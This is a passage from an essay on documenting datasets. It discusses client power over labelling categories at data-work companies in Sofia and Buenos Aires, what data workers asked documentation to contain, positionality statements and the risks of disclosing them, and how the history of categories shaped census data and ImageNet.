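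Third, many interviewees regarded documentation as a burden. An engineer at an American start-up ranked it below several more pressing jobs, and one in Barcelona said he could not drop his deadlines for it. Nati, an analyst in Buenos Aires, said that if a client buys eighty hours of work and the team spends twenty of them documenting, the job doesn't pay. The computer-vision companies seemed the least inclined to document anything, although they make most of the decisions that a reader would want explained.

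The last heading is intelligibility. The Buenos Aires company had recorded the same project objectives in three documents, and staff often did not know where to look or whether a record existed. In Sofia, Eva had heard many complaints that workers did not read the training documents. She attributed this to their limited English and schooling. Documentation about power would have the same problem if the less powerful party could not read it.

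The researchers chose impact-sourcing companies partly because these were the most open to a visit and partly because they expected tensions over power to be more prominent there. The findings therefore show how a client's authority can operate, but not how often it does so across the industry.

### An order for five ethnicities

A Western European company that makes identification and verification systems once ordered pictures of diverse human faces from the Sofia company. The client defined diversity as "five different ethnicities": Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian.

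A standard datasheet for this collection could state that it contains photographs of faces and identifies five subpopulations, that a Western European company commissioned it to train identification systems, and that contractors of a company in Sofia gathered the pictures for piece-rate pay. It would also give the number of pictures in each group, the dates, and whether the people photographed consented. This information would help someone decide whether to use the data.

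Questions about power would call for different information. The fieldwork answers some of them.

| Question | What the fieldwork shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the five categories? | The client, in written instructions | Which person chose them, and whether anyone suggested others |
| Why these categories? | The planned product needed categories that do not overlap | Why five, and why these five |
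| Who doubted them? | Eva, who told the researchers it was "very debatable" whether they could classify everyone | Whether she told the client, and what the workers and the people in the pictures thought |
| Who could refuse? | Nobody negotiated the categories, and the company's rule was to do what the client ordered | Whether a contractor who turned the job down would have got another |

The answers are more informative when compared with the phone-photograph job, for which the same company used seven ethnicities. Under one scheme, a Japanese face is "Asian" and a Syrian face has a category. Under the other, the Japanese face is "Japanese" and the Syrian face has no category. Neither list can be a neutral description of humanity, and each presumably suited its client's planned product. A team that wanted to combine the data would see the mismatch in the two datasheets but not the reason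 for it, and might wrongly conclude that one client had been more careful.

"Who could refuse?" is also a better question than "Who had power?", because the same person can have a lot of power in one relationship and little in another. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), which proposes a method for language research, makes this point about dominant and minoritised people in general. Eva decided what work her contractors received but deferred to her clients. A prompt that asked how much power she had would have no single correct answer, but she could say quite precisely which instructions she could refuse and what the consequences would have been for her.

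An identification system will sort people who had no part in the contract. The company in Sofia was one of the few places where somebody could have raised a problem on their behalf before the system existed. A client might object that customers decide what they pay for, but that argument is stronger when the customer is the one who has to live with the product. Miceli and colleagues say that ethical precautions cost money that clients cannot or will not spend, and they do not accuse clients of bad intentions.

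### What data workers asked for

So far the questions have come from researchers. In *Documenting Data Production Processes*, Miceli and colleagues returned to the two companies to find out what data workers wanted from documentation. They held five workshop sessions in October and November 2021. Thirteen data workers and four managers took part in Buenos Aires. By then the Sofia company had passed most of its work to a partner organisation in Syria, and thirteen data workers from there joined online with an Arabic interpreter.

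One session included a client, a group of three researchers at a Nordic university who were building a safety system for a harbour. The Syrian workers had labelled people and vehicles in the system's thermal video. The organisers had the researchers play the part of data workers and write down what they would need to know. The researchers thought of label types, difficult cases and the required precision. The real data workers then added two things the researchers had missed: what they would earn, and whether the data might harm the people in it or distress the people labelling it.

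The workshops produced ten questions that documentation should answer:

- Who is the requester?
- Who else is working on the project?
- What kind of data is this, and where does it come from?
- What will the data be used for?
- What should workers do with the data?
- Which tools will they use?
- How difficult is the task?
- How much does the project pay each worker?
- How has the project changed over time?
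- What did everyone learn from it?

Workers' priorities differed with their terms of employment. The Syrian workers split each project's budget equally, regardless of effort, so they cared about pay and how many people would share it. The workers in Buenos Aires had fixed salaries and periodic performance reviews, and they put more weight on the client's quality standards. The Syrian workers also suggested asking clients to promise in writing not to use personal data harmfully.

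Almost all of these are factual questions, and a manager could answer most of them in a few lines. None is about who chose the categories or what the client takes for granted. This fits poorly with the theory behind reflexive documentation, which centres on unexamined assumptions. Perhaps the workers had got used to the categories, as the theory predicts. They may also have had more urgent concerns, since they mostly talked about earning a living wage at the session without managers. Either way, the workshops support prompts about pay, purpose and client much more directly than prompts about assumptions.

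They also changed the intended reader. Datasheets are for people who will use a finished dataset, but these workers wanted answers before the work began, while they could still decide how much of it to take on.

The companies' managers influenced who could take part, which limits how far the results can be trusted. In Buenos Aires they repeatedly declined to invite a client, and they turned down a workers-only session, citing scheduling. Only the Syrian group met without its managers, so workers' silence about a topic in Buenos Aires may be weak evidence of what they thought.

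Other projects give participants more control. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes multilingual workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news stories about gender-related violence. The workshops aimed to build a community and to disrupt the usual ranking of whose knowledge counts. These participants have recognised expertise, which a contractor in Syria usually cannot claim in front of a client. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli describes a project in which data workers do the research themselves, after years when she had travelled to collect their stories.

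Participation can also be shallow. *Power to the People?* (2022) examines group activities for writing Data Cards, which are structured dataset summaries. These activities can encourage reflexivity, but their main aim is a better dataset, so the organisers assign participants fixed roles and clear tasks. People who can comment only on finished categories have not gained a say in choosing them. Domínguez Hernández and Galanos (2023), in *A toolkit of dilemmas*, warn that small participatory projects may struggle to find funding, burden marginalised people with extra work, or serve as "participation washing", where consultation makes a decision look shared. The 2021 workshops illustrate the cost, as they paid €15 an hour, while the data workers in Buenos Aires earned less than two dollars an hour in their jobs.

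### Client secrecy

Clients often treat the information needed to answer questions about power as confidential. The Spanish client that supplied the car-damage photographs in Sofia asked the researchers not to publish its instructions and labels because it considered them a strategic advantage. The researchers had already signed non-disclosure agreements to gain access to both companies. Their account of who imposes categories therefore omits the categories in one of its three main cases.

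Secrecy also keeps information from data workers. Ali did not know what the car-damage labels were for. By 2020 the Sofia company had built a database of all its past projects, but its data workers could not open it. Managers at the Buenos Aires company restricted access to its project wikis because clients often asked them to. When workers asked to see the complete versions, the managers replied that the information was sensitive.

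Keeping details of a dataset secret is sometimes justified. One client in Latin America ordered images of false identity cards to train a program that screens IDs, and workers made them by altering pictures of genuine cards. Publishing a description of the alterations would help forgers learn what the program detects. But the client could still have disclosed who wrote the labelling instructions and whether workers could question them, since neither would reveal how the cards were altered.

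Workshop participants proposed restricting personal information separately from information that concerns the whole group, so that one sensitive detail wouldn't restrict access to an entire document. The proposal doesn't help when the client considers its name, product or categories sensitive, because the client still decides what counts as confidential.

### Records that monitor workers

A record of who did what can also be used to supervise the people in it. In 2019 the Buenos Aires company tracked three measures of each worker's performance on one project and was about to add a fourth. Its quality department turned such measures into a scoreboard that the whole company could see. Even when the team fixed a mistake before the client noticed, the company recorded who had made it. The practice seems to extend beyond this company. Researchers who visited two sites for *Making Data Work Count*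 (2023) found that monitoring and tracking were central across annotation projects, and that numbers and counts defined much of the work.

The Syrian workers had a related problem. They shared accounts on their labelling tools and recorded each person's annotation count in a spreadsheet that every colleague could read and edit. One participant defended this as a matter of mutual trust. Others answered that trust was irrelevant, since the free tools gave them neither privacy nor a secure record of their work.

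Workers at both companies asked for a log with the date, time and author of every update to a project's documentation. The log would protect workers if a client blamed them for following instructions that had since changed. But managers could also use it to see who had written each complaint. In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli and colleagues expect that even well-informed workers would hesitate to question accepted practices in documentation, because of the hierarchy above them or the risk of being banned.

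As a compromise, the Syrian workers suggested that documentation state what a project pays but keep each person's earnings private. Documentation could also report objections without naming who raised them. This works for a large workforce, but the phone-photograph project in Sofia had only three annotators besides the founder, and she could easily have guessed who had objected.

### Who holds the pen

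The Buenos Aires company took criticism of its scoreboard seriously. Nati asked her colleagues what they needed, and the company replaced much of its old documentation with wikis meant to teach workers about each project. Then clients started to read the wikis, share them with their own staff and request additions. The company's workers did most of the writing and felt the extra load. Within about a year, a team leader was asking herself "who am I doing this for?", and her answer was mostly the client. The wikis had shifted toward serving the client because the client was paying, though nobody had intended to take them away from the workers.

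Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the strongest party from deciding what a document contains. In the 2020 study, Miceli and colleagues want clients to record the instructions they gave, the platform they chose and how they resolved ambiguities. They also suggest prompts such as "Whose rationale is behind the taxonomies that were applied to data?" This gives the work to the party with the money and the knowledge, but it also means that only the client reports on what the client did.

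The 2021 paper instead proposes a shared document that passes between the companies and is written by everyone involved. To object, a labelling company would have to contradict its customer in writing, and few would do so unless the customer had invited it. Miceli and colleagues hope that companies will see benefits for themselves in preserving know-how, holding partners to agreements, preparing for audits and complying with regulation. But a company can preserve know-how and hold partners to agreements without recording any objections, as both of these companies already did.

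The workshop study recommends that documents preserve conflicting views instead of pushing everyone towards consensus. In a case like PASCAL VOC, where an organiser's correction replaced the annotator's label, the document would at least record the annotator's reading. Other researchers could later check whether the disagreements pointed to a bad category, although the recommendation does not oblige anyone to read or act on the objections.

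One existing document, the "scope of work", helps a weaker party. The Sofia company and its client complete it before each project to fix tasks, deadlines and payment, and the company can cite it if the client later demands more. It works because both sides accept the terms in advance, both have a copy, and money depends on it. The data workers had no such protection. The forms dealt only with managers and clients, and were in English, which most of the Syrian workers could not read. An Arabic version that stated the pay, the difficulty and the grounds for rejecting work would answer several of the workers' ten questions. They would still have no part in setting the price, which the client and the Sofia company negotiated.

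Data workers can also create a record without asking the client. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), the union ACMU and the organisation PersonalData.IO spent seven months mapping the companies involved in African data work. Union members supplied what they knew from their jobs, and a data scientist combined it. The partners agreed on the budget and jointly wrote the consent form for a survey of other workers, which the union distributed. No client could edit the result. But the map depends on what the union's members know, and annotators like Ali often do not know what their labels are for.

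## Positionality: what creators and annotators might say about themselves

Waseem and Hovy's choice of search terms for collecting hate-speech tweets depended on what they had read, whom they knew and what they took hate speech to be. The data statement for their dataset could easily have included their ages and incomes, but those details would not have explained why they searched for one word and not another.

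In a *positionality statement*, authors describe their positionality and how it affects their work. The practice comes from anthropology and sociology. According to *Using positionality and reflexivity to support equity in partnership‐driven research*, authors usually cover their biography, affiliations and personal motivations.

### Positionality and other facts about a person

*NLPositionality* (2023), a study of bias in language datasets and models, defines positionality as the perspectives people hold because of their demographics, identity and life experiences. Combatting Bias' *Positionality*, an entry in a vocabulary of bias, puts more weight on a person's place within "systems of power and oppression". Under either definition, a list of personal details is incomplete unless it also explains how they affect the way the person sees the world.

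A hypothetical team labels patients' messages to a clinic as "urgent" or "can wait" to train a program to sort them. One member is a 52-year-old Welsh woman (demographic data). She works at a teaching hospital (her institutional affiliation) and owns shares in the company that will sell the program (a conflict of interest, since she gains if the results look good). Her labels reflect her earlier work as a nurse rather than any of these details. On night shifts she learned that older patients who apologise for writing are often seriously ill, so she marks their messages as urgent. A colleague of the same age and sex at the same hospital who had never worked on a ward might let them wait.

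Positionality and conflicts of interest overlap, since an affiliation can affect a dataset. *NLPositionality* gives the example of a researcher who chooses training data because a coworker made it. But people can usually get rid of a conflict of interest. A former nurse can sell shares that create a conflict, but she cannot forget her night shifts, and nobody would want her to. *Positionality statements in science*, a defence of the practice, argues that having a position does not make a scientist biased, though ignoring its influence can.

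A nurse's experience could mislead her as an annotator. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which annotators marked whether a text expressed a relation between medical terms. Medical experts were more likely than other people to mark relations that the text did not express, because they already knew them to be true. Similarly, a nurse may read an illness into a message from someone who is only being polite.

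The team could introduce itself like this:

> We are two women and a man. Two of us are white and one is British Indian. We all work at a teaching hospital.

Or it could write:

> One of us was a ward nurse for eleven years and wrote the rule that an apologetic message from an older patient is urgent. The other two would have let most of these messages wait. None of us has needed an interpreter to see a doctor, and we thought about machine-translated messages only after we had finished labelling. Our labels for the translated messages are probably our least reliable.

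Readers of the list of identities have to work out for themselves how two women and a man would affect the labels, and many will rely on stereotypes. The longer statement doesn't give anyone's race or gender, but it lets someone who wants to use the dataset find the apologetic messages, relabel them under another rule, and check the translated ones.

Real statements differ in the same way. De Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024), in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, searched 131 papers on diversity in software engineering for such statements. In one paper, about gender and perceptions of performance, the authors mentioned that they were two women and two men, as a safeguard against biased interpretation. In another, a team of Black men and women who had interviewed Black women in computing wrote that they had kept experiences that diverged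 from their own, so readers know which mistake the team was trying to avoid.

In the blog post *My Positionality Statement*, a psychologist objects that a person's positionality is the sum of everything she is and has done, so no short statement can cover it in a scientifically serious way. This is a problem for anyone who starts with herself when deciding what to mention. *Improving transparency in conservation social science research* suggests the prompt "Which of my attributes may shape my research decisions and outcomes?" and follows it with a long list of attributes.

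Starting with the decision seems easier. A creator who asks why she counted apologies as urgent will quickly think of the night shifts and may never think of her religion. But this method works only for decisions she knows she made. The imaginary team remembered translated messages late and might never have remembered them.

### What CrowdWorkSheets asks about annotators

Díaz and colleagues designed CrowdWorkSheets for datasets that crowdworkers label. They object to the common assumption that crowdworkers are interchangeable. For example, more than 60% of American crowdworkers are women, while in most other countries the majority are men. Among people who have experienced online abuse, women are more likely than men to identify it as abuse. A creator who hires only Americans for their fluent English may therefore get different labels for sexual harassment without having considered gender.

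The template has 25 prompts, each group of which follows some advice on what to consider.

| Stage | Prompts | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|
| Task formulation | 5 | Subjective parts of the task, assumptions about annotators, the instructions and how the team tested them, risks to annotators |
| Selecting annotators | 6 | Perspectives the team sought or screened out, demographic selection and statistics, whether affected communities are in the pool |
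| Platform and infrastructure | 5 | The platform and the reasons for choosing it, channels for feedback, pay |
| Analysis and evaluation | 4 | The meaning of quality, patterns of disagreement, how individual answers became final labels |
| Release and maintenance | 5 | Whether labels may go out of date, control over use, whether annotators can withdraw their data |

Bender and Friedman's data statement already covered annotators' demographics. Díaz and colleagues also want creators to say whether they have reason to believe these characteristics affected the labels, and why. Their other prompts about selection include "Are there certain perspectives that should be privileged?" and a similar question about perspectives that would be harmful to include.

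They illustrate the template with an imaginary team that wants labels for 20,000 English-language tweets on a four-point scale of "toxicity". The team selects annotators who have experienced online harassment, aims for a balance of men and women, and makes sure that at least a tenth are over 65. It reports that the pool has more women and people of colour than the platform as a whole, and that people who have experienced harassment may be more likely to call a tweet toxic. A company that uses the labels then knows the probable direction of their bias.

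The same example has plenty of information about the annotators' positions but very little about those of the team that chose them. To keep out people who take part in hateful online communities, the team picks several tweets that its members consider unambiguously toxic and rejects any annotator who labels them otherwise. This may well keep out bigots, but it could also keep out someone who recognises an insult that members of a group use affectionately among themselves. The test depends on the team's own judgement, yet the template has no prompt about who the team members are or whether they disagreed over the test tweets.

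### Asking the annotators themselves

In CrowdWorkSheets, creators describe their annotators. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) instead invited annotators to explain how their own positions affected each judgement, a method they call "reflexive annotating". They studied alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, which relies on many such judgements.

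Thirty people aged 19 to 67 took part through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Fourteen identified as male, thirteen as female and three as non-binary. Seventeen described themselves as white and ten as Black. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 32 minutes on average, though one finished in 10 minutes and another took 67. Five later gave hour-long interviews.

Each participant first wrote down her ethnicity, gender and ability, then noted how these had helped or hindered her in areas such as education and work. Next she rated the fairness of two short texts, a vacancy for a secretary and an advertisement for beauty products, both of which the researchers had loaded with gender cues. Finally she highlighted passages that struck her as fair or unfair. She labelled each passage with parts of her identity, choosing from a list of eleven or adding her own, and wrote a short explanation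 for each.

Participants considered different parts of their identity relevant to different texts, but a table of demographics gives each annotator one fixed description. One Black woman objected to the job vacancy as a woman, because it referred to a male-dominated executive team, and to the beauty advertisement as a Black person, because it seemed to treat darker skin as inferior. A non-binary participant drew on both their feminist commitments and the sex assigned to them at birth. Another participant, who had never encountered the kind of discrimination in question, judged the vacancy by imagining himself as a rejected applicant, which no demographic category would reveal.

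Some participants changed their minds. One who had rated a job vacancy "very fair" noticed on a second look that requiring native English speakers would exclude bilingual people with perfect English. Others described the limits of what they knew. One woman said she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people.

The explanations did not always match the categories. One woman wrote mostly about people too poor to buy luxury products but tagged the passage "Gender". Anybody who analysed only the tags would have misunderstood her objection.

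These answers contain more than a demographic table does, but the study can't show that the reflexive questions were responsible. Every participant did the identity exercises, so there was no comparison group that only explained its ratings. The woman who noticed the language requirement might have noticed it on any second reading. Participants had also just written about their ethnicity and gender, and the final task required them to name a part of their identity, so it is unsurprising that they did. A trial in which half the annotators answered only "Why did you give this rating?" would be a much better test.

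Arzberger and Offerman each coded the full set of answers, then compared interpretations. They did not calculate inter-rater reliability because they regard interpretation as part of the analysis. Their themes are therefore better evidence of what annotators may say than of how often they say it.

The questions also upset some participants. One man said that remembering his childhood experiences of assimilation could be "a little bit emotional". A white woman felt guilty about her advantages and found them awkward to think about. Another was uncomfortable sharing personal details until she was reassured that Prolific would not share her data. Anonymity made some participants more willing to answer, including the man with the childhood memories, who liked being alone at his computer.

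A few people wrote almost nothing. One man's entire explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as "strategic withdrawal", a choice not to invest more thought or feeling in the task. That may be right, but crowdwork rewards speed, and a worker in a hurry would write the same thing.

The privacy risk grows as the answers become more detailed, because an account of growing up in a particular family may fit only one person, whereas thousands share an age and ethnicity. Arzberger and colleagues warn that someone could identify a worker by combining harmless-looking details, even in data without names, so they paraphrased the sample explanations in one of their figures. They also suggest keeping the method for high-stakes or morally complicated material because it takes so long. At sixteen minutes per text, the imaginary team's 20,000 tweets would take over 5,000 hours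 even with one annotator per tweet, although the sixteen minutes include introductory exercises that each worker would need to do only once.

A cheaper approach relies on annotators' labels instead of asking them about themselves. *Model Positionality and Computational Reflexivity* (Cambo, 2022) summarises a method Cambo developed with Darren Gergle, which treats each person's labels as a "fingerprint" and groups people who gave similar labels to similar content. They tried it on a dataset of Wikipedia comments with more than 3,000 annotators. The method can reveal that one group consistently disagrees with another, including groups that no demographic form would have anticipated, but it cannot reveal why. It also makes inferences that workers may never hear about, whereas they could decline to answer a question.

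### The risks of disclosure

The annotators in *Label from Somewhere* were anonymous, but dataset creators usually publish under their own names, so anything they disclose about themselves stays attached to them. In *Embracing Four Tensions in Human-Computer Interaction Research with Marginalized People*, Liang, Munson and Kientz (2021) used interviews and surveys to study the experiences of 24 researchers, mostly in the United States. They identified disclosure as one of four tensions, along with exploitation, membership and allyship.

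They warn that careless requests for positionality statements can cause some of the harms they are meant to reduce. An author can suffer for belonging to a group or for appearing not to belong to it. Suppose a gay researcher who is not out builds a dataset of homophobic abuse. He may face prejudice if he discloses his sexuality, but if he doesn't, readers may assume he is straight and think he should not be doing the work.

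Sannon and Forte (2022), in *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups*, also caution that disclosure may harm marginalised researchers. The risk depends partly on the political climate. For *Data Visualization Influencers* (2026), two early-career researchers in the United States studied misleading charts on the social network X. They withheld some aspects of their identities because of their topic and recent developments around immigration and human rights, but said that neither of them shared the political views the charts promoted.

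Positionality statements can also compromise anonymous peer review. Many computing venues hide authors' names from reviewers, but an unusual enough biography can reveal who an author is. De Sousa and colleagues found this concern in a survey of people who had published diversity research in software engineering, although only 21 of the 285 people invited replied. A journal could ask for the statement after accepting the paper, which would keep it from reviewers, but readers, employers and anyone else online could still see it.

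Experiments on readers suggest that disclosure can help or hurt, depending on who is reading. In *When research is me-search*, Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer (2021) gave 314 German participants a research proposal by a fictional Dr Lohr about reactions to queer employees. In one version, Dr Lohr identified as homosexual and affected by the research; in the other, neither was true.

On a six-point scale, average trust in Dr Lohr was 4.92 when the research was personal and 4.66 when it was not. The expected credibility of the findings hardly differed. The gain in trust came from participants with more positive attitudes to LGBTQ issues, and there was no clear effect among those with less positive attitudes. However, few people in the sample were hostile. Someone one standard deviation below average still scored about 3.9 out of 6 on the attitude scale, which is slightly favourable. Across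 their two experiments, which included 621 people in total, Altenmüller and colleagues report that readers with unfavourable attitudes trusted personally affected researchers less. In the second experiment, readers also extended their judgement of one researcher to the whole field.

Dr Lohr revealed something in both versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an author should disclose or stay silent. It does suggest that a disclosure may divide readers along existing lines of disagreement.

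Other findings depend on the setting. *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* reports three experiments in German in which academic expertise influenced how credible a science text seemed, while personal experience of the topic and gender did not. Eom, Molder and colleagues (2025), in *Race and gender biases persist in public perceptions of scientists' credibility*, surveyed 1,637 Americans and found that Black female scientists had more difficulty than their peers coming across as warm and competent. In contrast, PsyPost's *Study finds white evaluators favor black applicants when assessing diversity statements* describes experiments in which revealing an applicant's race could raise ratings. But evaluators expect race to be relevant in a diversity statement, which usually isn't the case for a dataset's documentation. None of these studies tested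 a full positionality statement on peer reviewers or on people choosing a dataset.

Saying nothing about their identity doesn't fully protect authors from being judged on it. *Making the Invisible Visible* (2021), which discusses disclosure by people who make charts and graphs, points to evidence that readers guess an author's identity from cues such as a paper's subject, then judge the author by that guess.

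### Confession and authority

Some of the harshest critics of positionality statements are scholars who want more attention to power. Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality*, write about international relations, where scholars increasingly declare their positionality and confess their privilege. They argue that confessing can benefit the researcher. When a white researcher admits that her background limits what she can see, readers credit her with having accounted for her biases, which strengthens her claim to the truth. The admission may also relieve her guilt, and it draws attention back to her and to her place above the people she studies.

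Gani and Khan draw on the experiences of scholars of colour and report that when they presented their argument, many women of colour recognised the problem. This is good evidence that some statements have this effect on some readers, but it does not show how common the effect is. Gani and Khan do not object to reflexivity that leads to criticism of harmful research or changes in practice. *Thinking through the micro-politics of disclosure/exposure while researching race and gender* (2026) repeats the argument that the method originally served white researchers, which may explain why it fits other people badly.

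Subramani (2026), in *Complicity or accountability?*, makes a similar complaint about global health and bioethics, arguing that thin statements can secure "moral innocence" for scholars who acknowledge their privilege and go on benefiting from it. Thin statements are common in computing too. De Sousa and colleagues report that 23% of the 88 papers in Sannon and Forte's review of privacy research had positionality statements. These were often brief and mainly gave the authors' identities, and most of the papers did not discuss how those identities might have influenced the research.

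In *Positionality and Its Problems*, Savolainen and colleagues (2023) reject positionality statements. They argue that a credible statement is impossible because the author writes it from the same position it describes. They also think the statements are unnecessary, because science reduces bias through open competition between researchers rather than through disclosures about their lives. They fear that asking for such disclosures undermines norms that keep research impartial, and would rather protect researchers' freedom and insist on transparent, rigorous methods. In a newspaper-style column the same year, Savolainen (2023) went further and called the statements a way to signal loyalty to "social justice" ideology and to particular identity groups.

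The argument from impossibility would also rule out people's accounts of their own methods, which journals require even though they are fallible. *Positionality statements in science* makes this comparison, noting that readers cannot be certain that authors have reported every excluded data point. An incomplete account of why a nurse chose a labelling rule is still more useful than no account.

The argument from competition is stronger. If a rival team can relabel the messages and compare results, nobody needs to know about the night shifts. But this works only if the original team has published the messages and the rule, and hospitals keep patients' messages private. Rivals also have to suspect the rule before they will test it. Savolainen and colleagues have a good case for datasets that anyone can inspect and relabel cheaply. For many others, a sentence about where a rule came from may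 be the only clue that it needs testing.

Gani and Khan's worry leads to a useful test of any positionality statement, which is whether it gives readers a reason to trust some particular part of the data less. Authors lose nothing by writing "We acknowledge our privilege," but they might lose users by writing "Our labels for translated messages are probably unreliable." Authors can still gain a general reputation for honesty from the second kind of admission, but at least they have given something up for it.

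### Statements by teams

Most datasets have several creators, whose positions do not combine into a single position. A team of two women and two men does not have a point of view halfway between male and female. If one member chose the categories and the other three cleaned the data, the average would be irrelevant. Listing everyone together can also mislead. If a company mentions a junior employee from the community the data describes, readers might assume that she approved the categories even if she never saw them.

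The statement in *Capturing pregnancy recognition trajectories*, a study that reuses survey data from four African countries, handles this better than most because readers can tell roughly who knew what and at which stage. The lead author discloses that she took no part in designing the original projects or collecting the data. The statement names the team members who led each project and says that the leader of the Nigerian one is Nigerian, has lived where it took place and drew on that experience. It also notes that all the authors now work at British or American institutions, and cites Gani and Khan on the limits of such statements.

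Arzberger and colleagues also published a team statement. They disclose that none of them relies on crowdwork for income and that they can buy workers' time on platforms where other people earn a living. Most are white and several are women, which they say influenced how they think about fairness. They do not connect these disclosures to particular choices, such as having every participant begin with ethnicity, gender and ability rather than, say, income, which a team that relied on crowdwork might have put first. They explain their choice of starting topics on practical grounds, as a mix of familiar and less familiar ones.

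When a client sets the categories for a commercial dataset, a contractor manages the job and freelancers apply the labels, no single group can use "we" to speak for everybody in a positionality statement. The contractor cannot explain the client's background, and probably shouldn't try. Attributing each decision to whoever made it would at least prevent the annotators' biographies from being used in place of the client's.

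### Saying less about identity

A positionality statement need not disclose an identity, and this is the best reply to the worries about disclosure. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues, 2023) calls for positionality statements in papers on responsible AI, and cites Liang and colleagues to show that authors can leave out demographic and other sensitive details. Authors can instead describe their disciplines, their goals and the perspective from which they approached the work. Those who believe that their worldview had no effect can say so. Olteanu's statement in the paper describes the influence of her research background and personal views.

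Sannon and Forte similarly suggest that researchers' training and commitments may matter more than their identities. This fits the clinic example, where eleven years of nursing, rather than being Welsh, explained the labels. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* encourages scholars to disclose their identities but lets them decide whether to do so and in how much detail.

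Not every dataset needs a positionality statement. *Positionality statements in science* advises researchers to consider how much a study depends on individual scientists' implicit decisions. By that standard, the creator of a dataset of laser distances can say very little, while one who decides which messages are urgent should say more. Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research* argues more broadly that choices about samples, categories and comparisons are never socially neutral. Even if that is true, some of those choices matter too little to justify a paragraph.

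Leaving out identity has drawbacks. Aims and commitments are easier to present flatteringly than facts such as a date of birth, and "we are committed to fairness" is no more informative than "we are two women and a man". Sometimes identity explains a judgement, as it did for the participant who saw an insult to her skin colour in an advertisement that others might have found harmless. Staying silent also protects authors less once most others in their field disclose, because readers start to draw conclusions from silence. A venue could preserve the option by asking all creators about their decisions and none about their identity, so that those who want to keep something private would not stand out.

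## Historical context and marginalisation: where the records and categories came from

A positionality statement describes the people who built a dataset. Others, such as the clerk who designed a form or the officer who filled it in, may have made many of the choices behind the data much earlier. A prompt about history is meant to document those earlier choices. But "history" can mean a dataset's provenance, the origin of its categories, or the past treatment of the people it describes, and a creator who has covered one may think she has covered all three.

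*Provenance* is how records reached a dataset. Since 2017 Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software to recognise asylum seekers' accents, and it does not disclose the data behind it. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) describes how the sound artist Pedro Oliveira traced the probable source to two collections of Arabic telephone conversations at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2019 the software had an error rate of 20%, and the office had used it 9,883 times in asylum cases. A lawyer who knew the provenance could check whether the recordings included anyone with her client's accent.

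The history of the categories covers who drew them up, when, and for what purpose. In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2019) compare the race options in two American censuses. The 1860 census had three options (White, Black and Mulatto), while the 1890 census had eight, including Quadroon, Octoroon, Chinese and Japanese. A researcher who combined the two censuses could know where every record came from and still mistake a change in the form for a change in the population. The client that ordered faces of "five different ethnicities" in Sofia left no history of its categories.

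Jo and Gebru reprint a *LIFE* magazine article from December 1941, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, that advised readers how to tell Japanese faces from Chinese ones. Someone who labels faces "Japanese" and "Chinese" today could get every label right without knowing that Americans once used this distinction to single out their neighbours.

*Marginalisation* is when institutions push some groups to the edge of public life. A marginalised group may be missing from the records because nobody thought its papers worth keeping, or the institutions that policed it may have recorded it in great detail. Collecting more data would help in the first case but could easily do harm in the second.

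### What archivists write down

Archivists have dealt with these problems for much longer than engineers have. Jo and Gebru place collection methods on a scale from "laissez-faire", where collectors take whatever a website offers, to "interventionist", where trained people compare each item with a stated purpose. They interviewed archivists at the Hoover Archives in Stanford about how interventionist collection works.

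The archive begins with a mission statement, which sets out the subjects it documents. A collection policy then specifies what it will and won't collect and where staff should look. When a set of papers turns up, archivists appraise it, judging whether it fits the mission, how rare and authentic it is, and what future generations might want from it. Finally, they index the papers and discard some as private or irrelevant. Committees write the mission statement and the policy, while professional curators and processors do the rest.

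Archivists record their decisions about what to collect, including what they turned away. Jo and Gebru consider this many-layered review unheard of in machine learning, where researchers tend to start from whatever is available. At least 21 papers at a 2019 language-processing conference used Twitter, other social media or online news, judging by their titles. WebText, the collection on which OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-2, consists of eight million documents linked from Reddit pages with at least three net upvotes. Reddit users in effect selected these documents by voting, presumably without knowing it.

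Careful records do not guarantee fair collections, but a written collecting policy at least lets later readers discover that archivists looked only for the papers of officials. Until social history became popular in the 1960s, archives mostly preserved the papers of governments and elites. Officials also destroy evidence, as Gestapo officers did when they burned their files at the end of the Second World War. Since the 1970s, many groups that official collections neglected have built *community archives*, which they own and describe in their own words. More than a million people reportedly take part in Britain alone.

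Jo and Gebru concede that archival methods add cost and delay. Some of these methods cannot work at the scale of machine learning. At a minute per document, appraising WebText would take one person more than seventy working years. Writing down the rule about upvotes, the reason for it and the kinds of writing it was likely to exclude would take an hour or two. Such a record is probably the most useful practice dataset creators can borrow from archivists, because the work doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

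### ImageNet's borrowed categories

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is an example of a dataset whose creators borrowed their categories. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) traces its history. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, started work on it in 2007 and completed a first version in 2009. It eventually contained about 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories.

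Li's project depended on WordNet, pictures from the web and paid online workers, which had only recently become available together. WordNet, which the psychologist George Miller began in the 1980s, is a database that arranges English words in a tree ("chair" comes under "seat", and "seat" under "furniture"). Li's team took its categories from WordNet's nouns, entered those words into several search engines and collected the resulting pictures, along with others from photo-sharing sites. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, then checked whether each picture matched its label.

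ImageNet took its labels for photographs of people from WordNet, including insults. Some of the other labels, such as "debtor" and "snob", describe things that nobody can see in a photograph, as Luccioni and Crawford (2024) point out in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*. The workers who checked the images could reject a picture as a poor example of its category, but rejecting the category itself was not part of their task.

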